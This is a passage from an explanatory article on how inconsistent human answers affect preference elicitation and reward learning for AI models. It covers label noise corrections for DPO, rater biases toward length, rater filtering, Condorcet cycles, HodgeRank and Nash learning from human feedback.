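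A single repeated question is a particularly poor way to find careless people. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, 77% of 161 Australians gave the same answer twice. If everyone made independent errors at the same rate, an error rate of about 13% would produce this result. Those who failed would then be no more careless than those who passed, and deleting them would not improve the data. The researchers found that removing people who failed either of the study's two tests made little difference to the relative size of the estimates, so they kept everyone. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* notes that random utility theory allows people to answer a repeated question differently, and that there is no consensus on what to do with those who do.

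In other studies, excluding inconsistent participants changes the conclusions. *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis* reports that 17 participants, a third of the sample, valued health states inconsistently. With everyone included, extra physiotherapy and an extra inhaled medicine made no statistically significant difference to how participants valued a health state. The differences became significant when the inconsistent participants were excluded.

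Excluding people who give illogical answers can reveal a real effect by removing noise, but it can also create a false one. Suppose that extra physiotherapy makes no difference to anyone, and that errors lead half of the participants to value the state with physiotherapy 0.05 too high and the other half to value it 0.05 too low. The average difference is zero. If the researchers exclude everyone who valued the state with physiotherapy more highly, because that seems illogical, the remaining participants will show an average loss of 0.05, all of it due to error. A test that uses the same answers as the main analysis can't be a neutral way to choose whom to include.

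Exclusion rules also differ in what they count as a failure. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* explains that researchers removed 84 of 996 respondents from the data for the English EQ-5D-5L values. Sixty-one had valued the worst state no lower than the mildest one they saw. The other 23 had given all ten states the same value, which is not contradictory. Some of them may have been bored, and others may have held the same conviction as the devout respondents in Indonesia, but we can't tell which from their answers alone.

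Keeping everyone can also bias the results if errors run in one direction. It is more defensible to exclude people on evidence that doesn't depend on which option they favoured, such as finishing faster than anyone could read the questions, and to report the results with and without them.

### What behaviour alone cannot show

Each of these cases needed something beyond the answers themselves, such as a known score, a stated reason or a flaw in the interview. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this need is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour in every possible situation is her policy, π. An explanation fits if

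p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is that a planner can ignore R and always produce π. A person's behavior is therefore compatible with her wanting anything, given suitable biases.

Take a casino player who chooses the P-bet but puts a higher price on the $-bet. All the following explanations predict her answers perfectly.

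| What she wants | How she turns it into answers |
|---|---|
| the P-bet more | chooses well, but overprices large prizes |
| the $-bet more | prices well, but falls for good odds when choosing |
| to give exactly the answers she gives | does so without error |
| to avoid giving those answers | gets everything wrong |
| nothing | follows a fixed habit |

Asking her in more ways doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how she would answer every question in every form. More data can't help either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the theorem, points out that evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. The choice between two such theories hardly matters in physics, but it matters a great deal with preferences, because someone who wants to buy the player one of the two bets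 has to know which she would rather have.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the last three in the table, absurd as they look, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Any complete explanation contains enough information to generate all the player's answers, and a few extra lines turn a program that generates them into the explanation "she wants to give exactly these answers". The absurd explanations are therefore always close to the shortest possible. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how much she overprices large prizes and in what circumstances. This is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about them. But they did prove that a person's preferences and their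 exact opposite are about equally simple, because reversing both what she wants and how she pursues it leaves her behaviour unchanged.

Nobody actually believes that the player wants to lose, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't suggest that anyone should. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. The paper calls these normative assumptions, because they include a view of what counts as deciding well. Several kinds can get around the theorem:

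- People choose better options more often than worse ones. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this, as does Birnbaum's true-and-error model when it sets every error rate below one half. Without such a limit, a woman who takes tea nine times in ten could be a coffee lover who is wrong 90% of the time. But the assumption treats any steady method effect as part of the preference.
- People have particular biases of a known form. Someone who assumes that prices exaggerate large prizes, and choices do not, can conclude that the casino player prefers the P-bet. Some researchers estimate specific biases, such as undue impatience, together with preferences. They can recover only the biases they thought to include.
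- Some answers have more authority than others, for instance those a person gives after seeing her own contradictions. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own rationality also change with the order of the questions and the arguments they hear.
- The process behind an answer reveals its purpose. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. If she decided by working out the odds from the cards, she probably wants his money. If she decided by reading his confidence, and called because she expected to lose, she may want to flatter him. An observer who could see her reasoning could tell the difference, but would still have to assume that the steps in it mean what they appear to mean.

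An experiment on elicitation methods can show that a new question produces fewer contradictions. To conclude that the question also gets closer to what people want, the researcher has to make an assumption about their preferences, and should state it. For health states, it is easy to accept that people do not prefer more pain to less, all else being equal, but it is much less obvious what to assume about two chatbot answers that differ in tone.

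### Which test for which cause?

The six causes of inconsistency and the misread question produce different patterns under ordinary assumptions: errors are independent and less common than correct answers, people defer because they can't decide and not to save effort, and they revise an answer because they have reconsidered it. The table below relies on these assumptions and covers one cause at a time, although several often occur together.

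No single test can show that a question was asked well. To tell a method effect from a cyclic preference, a researcher has to change the method. The new method should be another kind of choice, because scores and prices always produce a ranking and would hide a real cycle. Non-attitudes and incomparable options can both make people vary their answers and often put off choosing. Researchers can help separate the two by slightly improving one option. Someone who can't rank two jobs will still reliably choose a job with a higher salary over the same job with a lower one, but someone with no opinion about jobs may not. A misread question produces no contradictions, so only rewording it has much chance of revealing the misreading.

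| Cause | Repeat the question | Reword it | Change the method | Permit deferral | Invite revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice error | answers vary around one ranking | no steady shift | contradictions usually run both ways | few people defer, and errors remain | she corrects the slip |
| Method effect | the contradiction returns | a one-way shift, if wording is the cause | the contradiction changes or disappears | little change | she may change either answer, or follow the new layout |
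| Non-attitude | half of repeated choices differ, however long the gap | answers vary or follow the wording | answers are barely related | many people say "don't know" | she changes answers easily, in any direction |
| Changed preference | agreement falls as the gap grows | answers on the same day agree | answers on the same day agree | little change | she keeps the newer answer |
| Incomparable options | picks vary, or follow a habit such as taking the first option | picks may follow the order | answers may favour whatever the method makes prominent | she defers on these pairs, and the rest are more consistent | she has no reason to change one answer rather than another |
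| Cyclic preference | the cycle returns | the cycle remains | it remains in other choices, but scores can't show it | she still chooses | she understands the conflict and keeps every answer |
| Misread question | the same answers, with no contradiction | answers change once the meaning is clear | the misreading carries over | no change | she sees nothing to revise |

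## How should reward learning handle errors and effects of the question?

The usual way of training a reward model treats every contradiction as random error, which is more likely when two outputs are close in quality. This doesn't account for slips, because a tired rater can click the wrong button even when one output is plainly better. The simplest way to allow for slips is to assume that every label has the same chance, e, of being reversed.

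### Random errors keep the order

Suppose a share p of raters truly prefer response A to response B, and each rater reports the opposite of her preference with probability e. The share of labels that favour A is then

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the share of raters who prefer A, p, is 90% and the error rate e is 0.11, which makes about 20% of repeated answers flip, then the share of labels favouring A, q, will be about 81%. The log-odds, which the reward model uses as the gap between the two scores, shrink from 2.20 to 1.46. A still scores higher, because q is always on the same side of 50% as p when e is below one half.

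Errors shrink large differences in quality more than small ones. If the error rate e is 0.11, the log-odds can't exceed 2.09, because 11% of labels will favour B even if everybody prefers A. Error rates may also vary by subject. If raters make more mistakes about code than about recipes, the reward model's scores for different pieces of code will be too close together, and training will do less to improve the AI model's code.

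Developers can largely overcome random error by collecting more labels. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the AI model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They proved, for a simplified setting, that if the preferences are easy to tell apart and there are enough examples, the error on new examples stays near zero until close to half of the labels are flipped. If the preferences are harder to tell apart, training needs far more examples. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores about 0.5, after the researchers replaced half of its training labels with random ones. Its score fell more on reasoning and difficult conversations than on safety.

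### Errors that favour one answer

Suppose that A is short and accurate, B is long and padded, and 60% of raters truly prefer A. Those who prefer B always pick it, but those who prefer A pick B 30% of the time because they mistake its length for thoroughness. Only 42% of labels will favour A, so the reward model will give B the higher score. Here 18% of the labels are wrong. If raters had made the same number of mistakes at random, 56% of labels would have favoured A.

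A developer might attribute B's lead to chance after 100 comparisons, but after 10,000 she would be almost certain that B is better. Correcting for random flips with e at 0.18 makes the estimate worse, moving it from 42% to 37.5% when the true figure is 60%. Repeating the questions may not expose the problem either.

A confident tone would do the same damage if raters took it for accuracy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' working conditions could have the same effect. If prolonged stress pushes many raters' preferences in the same direction, averaging their ratings won't remove the shift, even if they work independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test for this but have not yet measured it.

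Position effects are easier to deal with, because the developer controls the layout. Suppose 40% of raters prefer A, but in a fifth of comparisons the rater takes whichever response comes first. If A always comes first, it gets 52% of the labels and wins. If the developer shuffles the order, A gets 42%, the same as if raters had made random errors 10% of the time. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that errors favouring one label are equivalent to symmetric errors, because the two responses can swap places. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of length, because a response has the same length in either position.

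### Training on labels that may be wrong

To correct for random errors, a developer needs to know the error rate, e. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5% repetition rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeating this many items estimates the average error rate well but any individual's poorly. Someone whose answers flip 20% of the time could easily flip on one to seven of 20 repeated items, so her estimated error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 23%.

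The developer can then correct the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for DPO. If a rater chose A over B, the corrected loss is

[ (1 − e) × L(A over B) − e × L(B over A) ] / (1 − 2e)

where L(A over B) is the usual loss for that choice and L(B over A) is the loss for the opposite choice. Averaged over many labels, some right and some wrong, this equals the loss that correct labels would have produced. When e is one half, the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. The guide puts most real error rates between 0.05 and 0.2, but it matters where in that range the true rate lies. If the developer in the first example assumed 0.2 instead of 0.11, the formula would tell her that 102% of raters prefer A.

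In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some kinds of pairs are mislabeled more often than others. They flipped labels based on features such as response length, trained AI models on the result, and measured how often the models picked the right response in clean data. Their own method estimates a separate error rate for each pair. The table shows the accuracy of a small model, Pythia-1B, on one dataset.

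| Training method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68% | 59% | 52% |
| DPO corrected for one fixed error rate | 70% | 62% | 48% |
| DPO with an error rate for each pair | 73% | 70% | 71% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the fixed correction did worse than no correction. The third method's advantage was smaller when an AI judge compared the responses that the models wrote. At the same 40%, the third method's responses beat a reference model's 70% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO. On a second dataset, the third method won 79% of the time and ordinary DPO 27%.

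Real errors would be harder to correct. Xu and colleagues simulated errors using features that included length, then gave their method length as an input. That input includes only the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference, not which one is longer. The method can therefore learn that people make more mistakes about long responses, but not that the mistakes favour the longer one, which is the bias that reversed the order in the example above. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested one-way errors by flipping labels to favour shorter responses. Its method gives less weight to suspicious pairs without modelling the errors, and it beat other robust methods on both random and length-based flips.

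### Correcting for the effect itself

If a developer suspects that length misleads her raters, she can add it to the model:

log-odds that a rater picks A = r(A) − r(B) + k × (length of A − length of B)

She then trains the AI model on r alone. Estimating k is the hard part. If longer responses win more often, she cannot tell from the comparisons whether raters mistake length for quality or longer responses really are better. To find out, she needs pairs that differ in length and as little else as possible.

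In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs by having an AI model rewrite responses to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The preferences of the AI models they tested conflicted with the majority of three people in 39.4% of cases. These conflicts probably came from a slight bias in the training data. For instance, when only one of two responses contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the altered response was always labelled as worse. Conflicts with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

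This correction requires someone to decide which features should not count. Reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did the people in the study, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of those cases. A developer who penalised lists on principle would override a preference that people seem to have.

Raters also use the scale differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 80. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits a separate straight line for each rater to convert the reward model's score into that person's scale, and pulls the lines of people with few ratings towards the average. On the PRISM ratings, this reduced the typical error in predicting a score from 25.5 points out of 100 to 23.3. The improvement on PluriHarms was similar, at just under 10%. But a rising line never changes which of two responses scores higher, so the model still ranked 68% of pairs correctly. The correction is useful when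 training depends on the size of the scores, but it can't correct a preference that the rater misreported.

### An error or another way of judging?

Whether an answer looks like a mistake depends on how the learning algorithm assumes people judge. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two short clips of a fast car. In one, it is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The car loses points for the scrape, so the first clip has the higher total. An algorithm that assumes people add up the points will treat a preference for the second clip as an error, but most people would say the second driver did better.

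Judging by regret instead of total points also favours the second driver. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices in a driving game better than total points did, and that rewards learned with the regret model led to better driving. They also proved that unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Comparisons based on total points don't always guarantee this. The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in a subject they don't know well.

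*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the opposite mismatch, in which people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they add up points. The algorithm then mistakes a measure of how good each decision was for the reward itself. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to chatbots, arguing that raters compare a response with a better one they can imagine. In all these cases, assuming a higher error rate would be the wrong fix because it would give less weight to preferences that people had reported accurately.

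### Does each class need its own rule?

Ghafouri and colleagues attach a different rule to each of their four classes.

| Class of answer | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | improve the question, and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | train on it, using methods that allow for different values |

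Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the view that a richer statistical model could make the classes unnecessary. Such a model could account for any pattern in the inconsistencies, for example by including an error rate for each rater and an adjustment for each item. They reply that the classes need different kinds of treatment. A model that treats all inconsistency as noise of varying strength cannot distinguish an answer that contains no information about a person's values from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same. They add that a standard noise model works poorly when inconsistency leans in one direction, as they believe it does in their data.

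The rival view is stronger for non-attitudes than this reply suggests. A pure guess is a label with an error rate of one half, and the method of Xu and colleagues gives such labels no weight in training, so it can exclude non-attitudes without anyone having to identify them. But no statistical model can estimate the effect of a wording if every rater saw the same wording. The classes are therefore most useful before training, when a developer decides what to vary and what to repeat. A good noise model can then use the results.

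### Does filtering help?

Ghafouri and colleagues did not show that filtering or weighting answers by consistency produces better reward models, and they call this an open question. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test since then in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. However, they judged raters by their agreement with other raters rather than their own consistency, and they trained AI models directly.

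Their method builds on one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer for each pair, estimates how often each rater gives the right answer, and uses these estimates to revise the answers. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle. It then drops pairs where the most probable answer is a tie, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The table shows the win rates of a version of Llama 3 against older GPT-4 models. This version was trained with DPO on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters.

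| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary votes, least confident answers removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighting only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Reliability estimates and weighting | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Removing the answers that raters were least sure about helped a little, and on Arena-Hard it did almost as well as estimating raters' reliability. The full method did best, but it also filtered the data, because its estimates raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% and the researchers dropped all ties. Part of its advantage may come from training on fewer contested pairs rather than from estimating reliability.

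Results were mixed with a different base model, Qwen2.5. The full method lowered DPO's score on Arena-Hard from 78.2% to 77.1%, but raised another training method's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 73.1% to 80.1%. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in. The gains on that dataset therefore provide little evidence about the reliability of actual people.

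Even when raters are properly identified, one reliability score per rater may be too crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that such a score stays fixed across contexts. For example, a nurse may be an excellent judge of medical answers but only guess when rating code.

Some developers filter by strength of preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgements, 291 of 673, because people had repeated the "slightly better" ones just 59% of the time. The final reward model predicted 72.8% of choices correctly, but this was measured only on "much better" judgements, so it doesn't show whether the filter helped.

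Dropping the weak preferences may have wasted information. When opinion is nearly balanced, the information in a label is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. If all the mismatches in the retest were independent errors, e was about 0.29 for weak preferences and 0.15 for strong ones, so a weak preference carried roughly a third as much information as a strong one. The 382 weak preferences that the researchers dropped would then have carried as much information as about 140 strong ones. These error rates come from only 75 repeated answers, but they support giving weak preferences less weight rather than dropping them.

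### What a filter throws away

Filtering raters by how often they agree with the majority can remove careful people who hold an unusual view. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that disagreed with the rest on some items. The more the two groups disagreed, the worse the standard methods became at recovering the minority's opinions. One standard method's estimates of how careful each rater was correlated with the true values at only 0.58. A method that allows each group its own right answer raised the correlation to 0.81.

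On real data, that method improved predictions of how people rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. It also requires each rater's group membership and enough labels from each group. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover the opinions of a group making up 30% of raters with 92% accuracy. For a group of 10%, it would have taken more than 15.

Disagreement between raters is often not a sign of carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses posts that raters labelled as hate speech or as merely offensive. The raters also highlighted the words that justified their choice. On a scale where 1 means identical highlights, the average overlap was 0.59 between raters who chose different labels and 0.57 between raters who chose the same label. People who hadn't read the posts properly would be unlikely to pick out the same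 words. The raters who disagreed seem to have noticed the same things but applied different thresholds for hate speech.

Developers can raise agreement scores by clarifying the instructions or by removing the raters or labels that diverge. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers collect labels, goes too far in arguing that high scores require removal. But removing people is often quicker than rewriting the instructions, so a developer with a target to meet has a reason to do it.

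Filtering raters by their consistency with themselves is safer in this respect, because someone with an unusual but settled view will repeat her answers and pass. The main drawback is that careful people also waver on hard cases, so a strict filter will leave a dataset made up largely of easy comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, random labels also did the most damage on reasoning and difficult conversations. A consistency filter may therefore first remove the pairs for which the developer most needs more labels, or raters who know the subject better.

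## How should reward learning handle cycles?

Three people with the flat hunter's three rankings produce a cycle of majority preferences, even though none of them is inconsistent. Researchers call such circles Condorcet cycles, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described them in the 1780s. Here the people are raters and the options are AI responses:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
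| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Each majority in the cycle is two to one, or log-odds of 0.69. To match all three, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if the raters had chosen at random.

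A more powerful reward model would not help. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that it can even make the problem more visible. A crude model that can't distinguish A from C has to give them the same score, so it never has to fit the whole cycle. In tests on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, models that distinguished more items lost less accuracy from confusing them but more from preferences that no set of scores could fit. The joke and sushi preferences came from each person's own ratings or rankings, which can't be cyclic, so any cycles in those data came from pooling different people's preferences.

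### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most data are neither perfectly ranked nor perfectly cyclic. Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye introduced a way to measure the mixture, called HodgeRank, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which appeared in a journal in 2011. Applied to log-odds, it finds the scores that minimise

Σ wᵢⱼ [ ℓᵢⱼ − (rᵢ − rⱼ) ]²

where ℓᵢⱼ is the log-odds that i beats j, wᵢⱼ is the weight given to that pair, and rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores. The differences between the fitted scores are the ranking part of the data. Whatever is left over is the cyclic part.

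Suppose three equally weighted pairs are compared, and A beats B 77% of the time, B beats C 71% of the time, and A beats C 65% of the time. The log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.6. They add up to 1.5, so the cyclic part is 0.5 on each pair. Subtracting it leaves 0.7, 0.4 and −1.1, which add up to zero and correspond to scores of 1.1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. The cyclic part accounts for 29% of the sum of the squared log-odds.

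This example has no Condorcet cycle, since the majorities rank A over B over C. It still has a cyclic part because A beats C by too little, given how easily A beats B and B beats C. The cyclic share therefore measures how far the data depart from a set of scores, and does not directly measure how often majorities form a cycle.

*Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) describes the size of the leftover part as a certificate of how reliable the ranking is, and explains that this part can be divided further into inconsistencies among items close together in the ranking and those among items far apart. The method does not reveal what caused either kind. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats the cyclic part as mainly noise and outliers, and uses it to find bad answers. But the three raters above gave only correct answers, and those answers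 together are entirely cyclic.

### How common are cycles in preference data?

The best recent evidence from people comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two AI models' answers and vote for the better one. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes. The cyclic share was 4.2%, but some of that is chance, because small samples never fit a set of scores exactly. When Xing simulated votes from a Bradley-Terry model with the same sample sizes, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of simulations.

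So the cyclic part is probably real but small. After a correction for chance, replacing the true vote shares with the best scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. In the three-rater example, the loss is 0.082 bits, about sixty times as much.

These votes are pooled across prompts as well as people, and Xing warns that pooling across prompts can produce a cyclic pattern by itself. One AI model might be best at code, another at essays and a third at arithmetic, with the rankings rotated like those of the three raters. A reward model would not have this problem, because it scores responses to one prompt at a time. Pooling could also hide cycles, because those on separate prompts could run in opposite directions and cancel out. The 4.2% is therefore a poor guide to how often people's preferences among responses to the same prompt are cyclic.

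Finding a cycle in one rater's answers is harder still. The rater has to compare all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, so someone who sees only one pair per prompt can never produce a cycle. Several recent studies count cycles within a single judge's choices, but the judges are AI models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but tested only AI judges for cycles. GPT-4o broke transitivity 4.7% of the time, Llama 4 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 15.3%. The test seems to cover only cases where the judge's first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a judge that guessed would fail half the time.

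*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four AI models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the documents produced at least one cycle of three summaries. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents, typically ones whose summaries were close in quality. In the worst case, 30% of all sets of three summaries formed a cycle, slightly more than the 25% expected from guessing. This pattern looks much more like choice error or indifference than a settled cyclic preference.

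Rates of intransitivity are hard to compare across studies because the studies define violations differently. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, also counts a violation when a judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C equal, which is not a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that an AI model's cycles may come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, as a person's can.

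### Are Condorcet cycles inevitable?

Some theoretical results make cycles look far more common than the Chatbot Arena votes suggest. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) assume in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that every rater has a strict ranking, so any cycle must come from pooling raters' rankings. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. When the researchers randomly drew the share of raters holding each ranking, about 6% of the simulated populations had a Condorcet cycle.

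They then proved that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds whether all rankings are equally likely or some responses tend to rank higher than others. A reward model can rank every pair of responses as the majority does only if there is no Condorcet cycle, so the researchers conclude that reward models will almost always misrepresent human preferences.

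The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a single cycle anywhere among the responses is enough to make it true. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three. If only one set in ten thousand were cyclic, there would still be about 16 cycles, yet a reward model could be right about nearly every pair. The proof for unequal responses also assumes a fixed limit on how much better one response can be than another, so a long list must contain many close rivals. That assumption may not hold in practice, because real raters agree that some responses are terrible. The theorem shows that we can't expect a reward model to represent preferences perfectly, but a developer needs to know how large the cyclic part of the preferences is and whether it affects the best responses.

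### Keeping a single score

A developer can keep using scores and accept the compromise they produce. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the data, such as who she is or what she wants the response for. They proved that when a Bradley-Terry model pools answers across hidden contexts, the compromise is to rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

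Fitting the reward model makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number. So if every pair of responses is compared equally often, the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) adds the condition that the reward model must be able to give any response any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, for an average win rate of 60%. Red loses to blue but beats green unanimously, for an average of 70%, so red gets the highest score even though most people rank blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but one argument for red is that nobody ranks it last.

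The effect of green is harder to defend. Everyone ranks green just below red, as if it were a slightly worse copy. Blue would win without green in the data, but adding green makes red win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the known faults of the Borda count. If an AI model produces many weaker variants of one answer in the training data, they could raise that answer's score in the same way.

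The fitted scores also depend on which pairs the developer asks about, even when the raters' preferences stay the same. In the three-rater cycle, if she asks about A and B ten times as often as about the other pairs, A scores about 0.6, C 0.3 and B 0. If she asks most often about B and C, B scores highest.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps Bradley-Terry scores and treats cycles as conflicts between labels that should be found and resolved before they dominate training. Roughly three quarters of its comparisons were on objective matters, and the cycles clustered among the more subjective ones. Pooling different tastes would produce cycles there, so some of the conflicting labels may have been accurate reports of different people's preferences.

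### Learning preferences between pairs

A general preference model takes two responses and estimates how likely people are to prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't assume that each response has a single score. The simplest version processes both responses together, which is slow when there are many to compare. A faster version represents each response as a vector and calculates the preference from the two vectors.

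In two dimensions, the positions can be points on a circle:

log-odds that A beats B = k × sin(angle from A to B)

Each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart and k is 0.8, the log-odds are 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A, matching the three raters' answers.

Now suppose a fourth response beats all three. It would need A, B and C to be within half a turn ahead of it, but no half-circle contains three points spaced that way. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions can make room for such a response, but that no fixed number is enough for every possible cycle. They therefore add an ordinary score:

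log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

This divides the data as HodgeRank does, except that the model learns both parts from the text of the responses. A response that is better than all the others can have a high score, while the cyclic term represents any cycles among the rest.

Huang and colleagues tested the model on cycles they constructed from a dataset with ratings on several qualities, so the experiment shows that the model can learn cycles but not that people have them. They also trained it on ordinary comparisons and tested how often it picked the best of several responses in RewardBench 2. With a small base model, its average accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best alternative. With a larger base model, it was 71.0%, compared with 70.1%.

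These gains are weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic. Most questions in the benchmark have a right answer, so a more flexible model could do better for other reasons. The researchers point to a subset where several answers are equally good, but judging by the reported percentages, it appears to contain only 102 questions, and the model beat the best alternative by one question with either base model. In one version, removing a design feature raised the average by 0.6 points, almost as much as the gain over ordinary scores. The model also didn't cleanly separate the ranking from the cyclic term. The positions should have averaged zero but didn't, and the researchers acknowledge that the cyclic term may have absorbed some of the ranking.

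### Finding a policy that no rival beats

A general preference model doesn't decide which response an AI model should give. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed an answer in 2024, called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). They treat the decision as a game in which two AI models each give a response and the one that people prefer wins. Training looks for a policy π, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each response, that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

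max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. No other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

In the three raters' cycle, a model that always answers A loses to C two times in three. If it answers A half the time and B and C a quarter each, C still wins 54% of the time. The only policy that no response beats more than half the time is to give each response a third of the time. Against A, this policy wins half the time when it also answers A, a third of the time when it answers B, and two thirds when it answers C, which averages 50%. It also averages 50% against B and C.

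Ordinary RLHF would instead keep the responses in their original proportions, because the three scores are equal and the usual penalty discourages departures from the original model. If the original model gave A 80% of the time, so would the trained one. With a very weak penalty, a chance difference between the scores could push the model towards giving a single response every time.

The Nash solution can be surprising when the majorities are unequal. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

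| Response | Average win rate | Share in the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 17% |
| B | 35% | 17% |
| C | 50% | 67% |

A Bradley-Terry model would give A the highest score. The Nash policy mostly gives C, because C beats a rival that answers A. Koriyama and Liang object that planning against the strongest opponent is pessimistic and may not suit an AI model whose users aren't trying to beat it. They propose a process that starts from one response and repeatedly moves to another, favouring those that people prefer to the current one. The policy then gives each response in proportion to how often the process visits it in the long run.

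Liu and colleagues see mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without ties or a penalty, the Nash solution mixes responses unless one beats all the others, and that such a winner becomes rare as the list of responses grows. But when there is such a winner, the Nash policy gives it every time, even if it wins each comparison by only 51% to 49%. Averaging win rates treats the minority better in the colour example, where the Nash policy would always choose blue, the last choice of two people in five.

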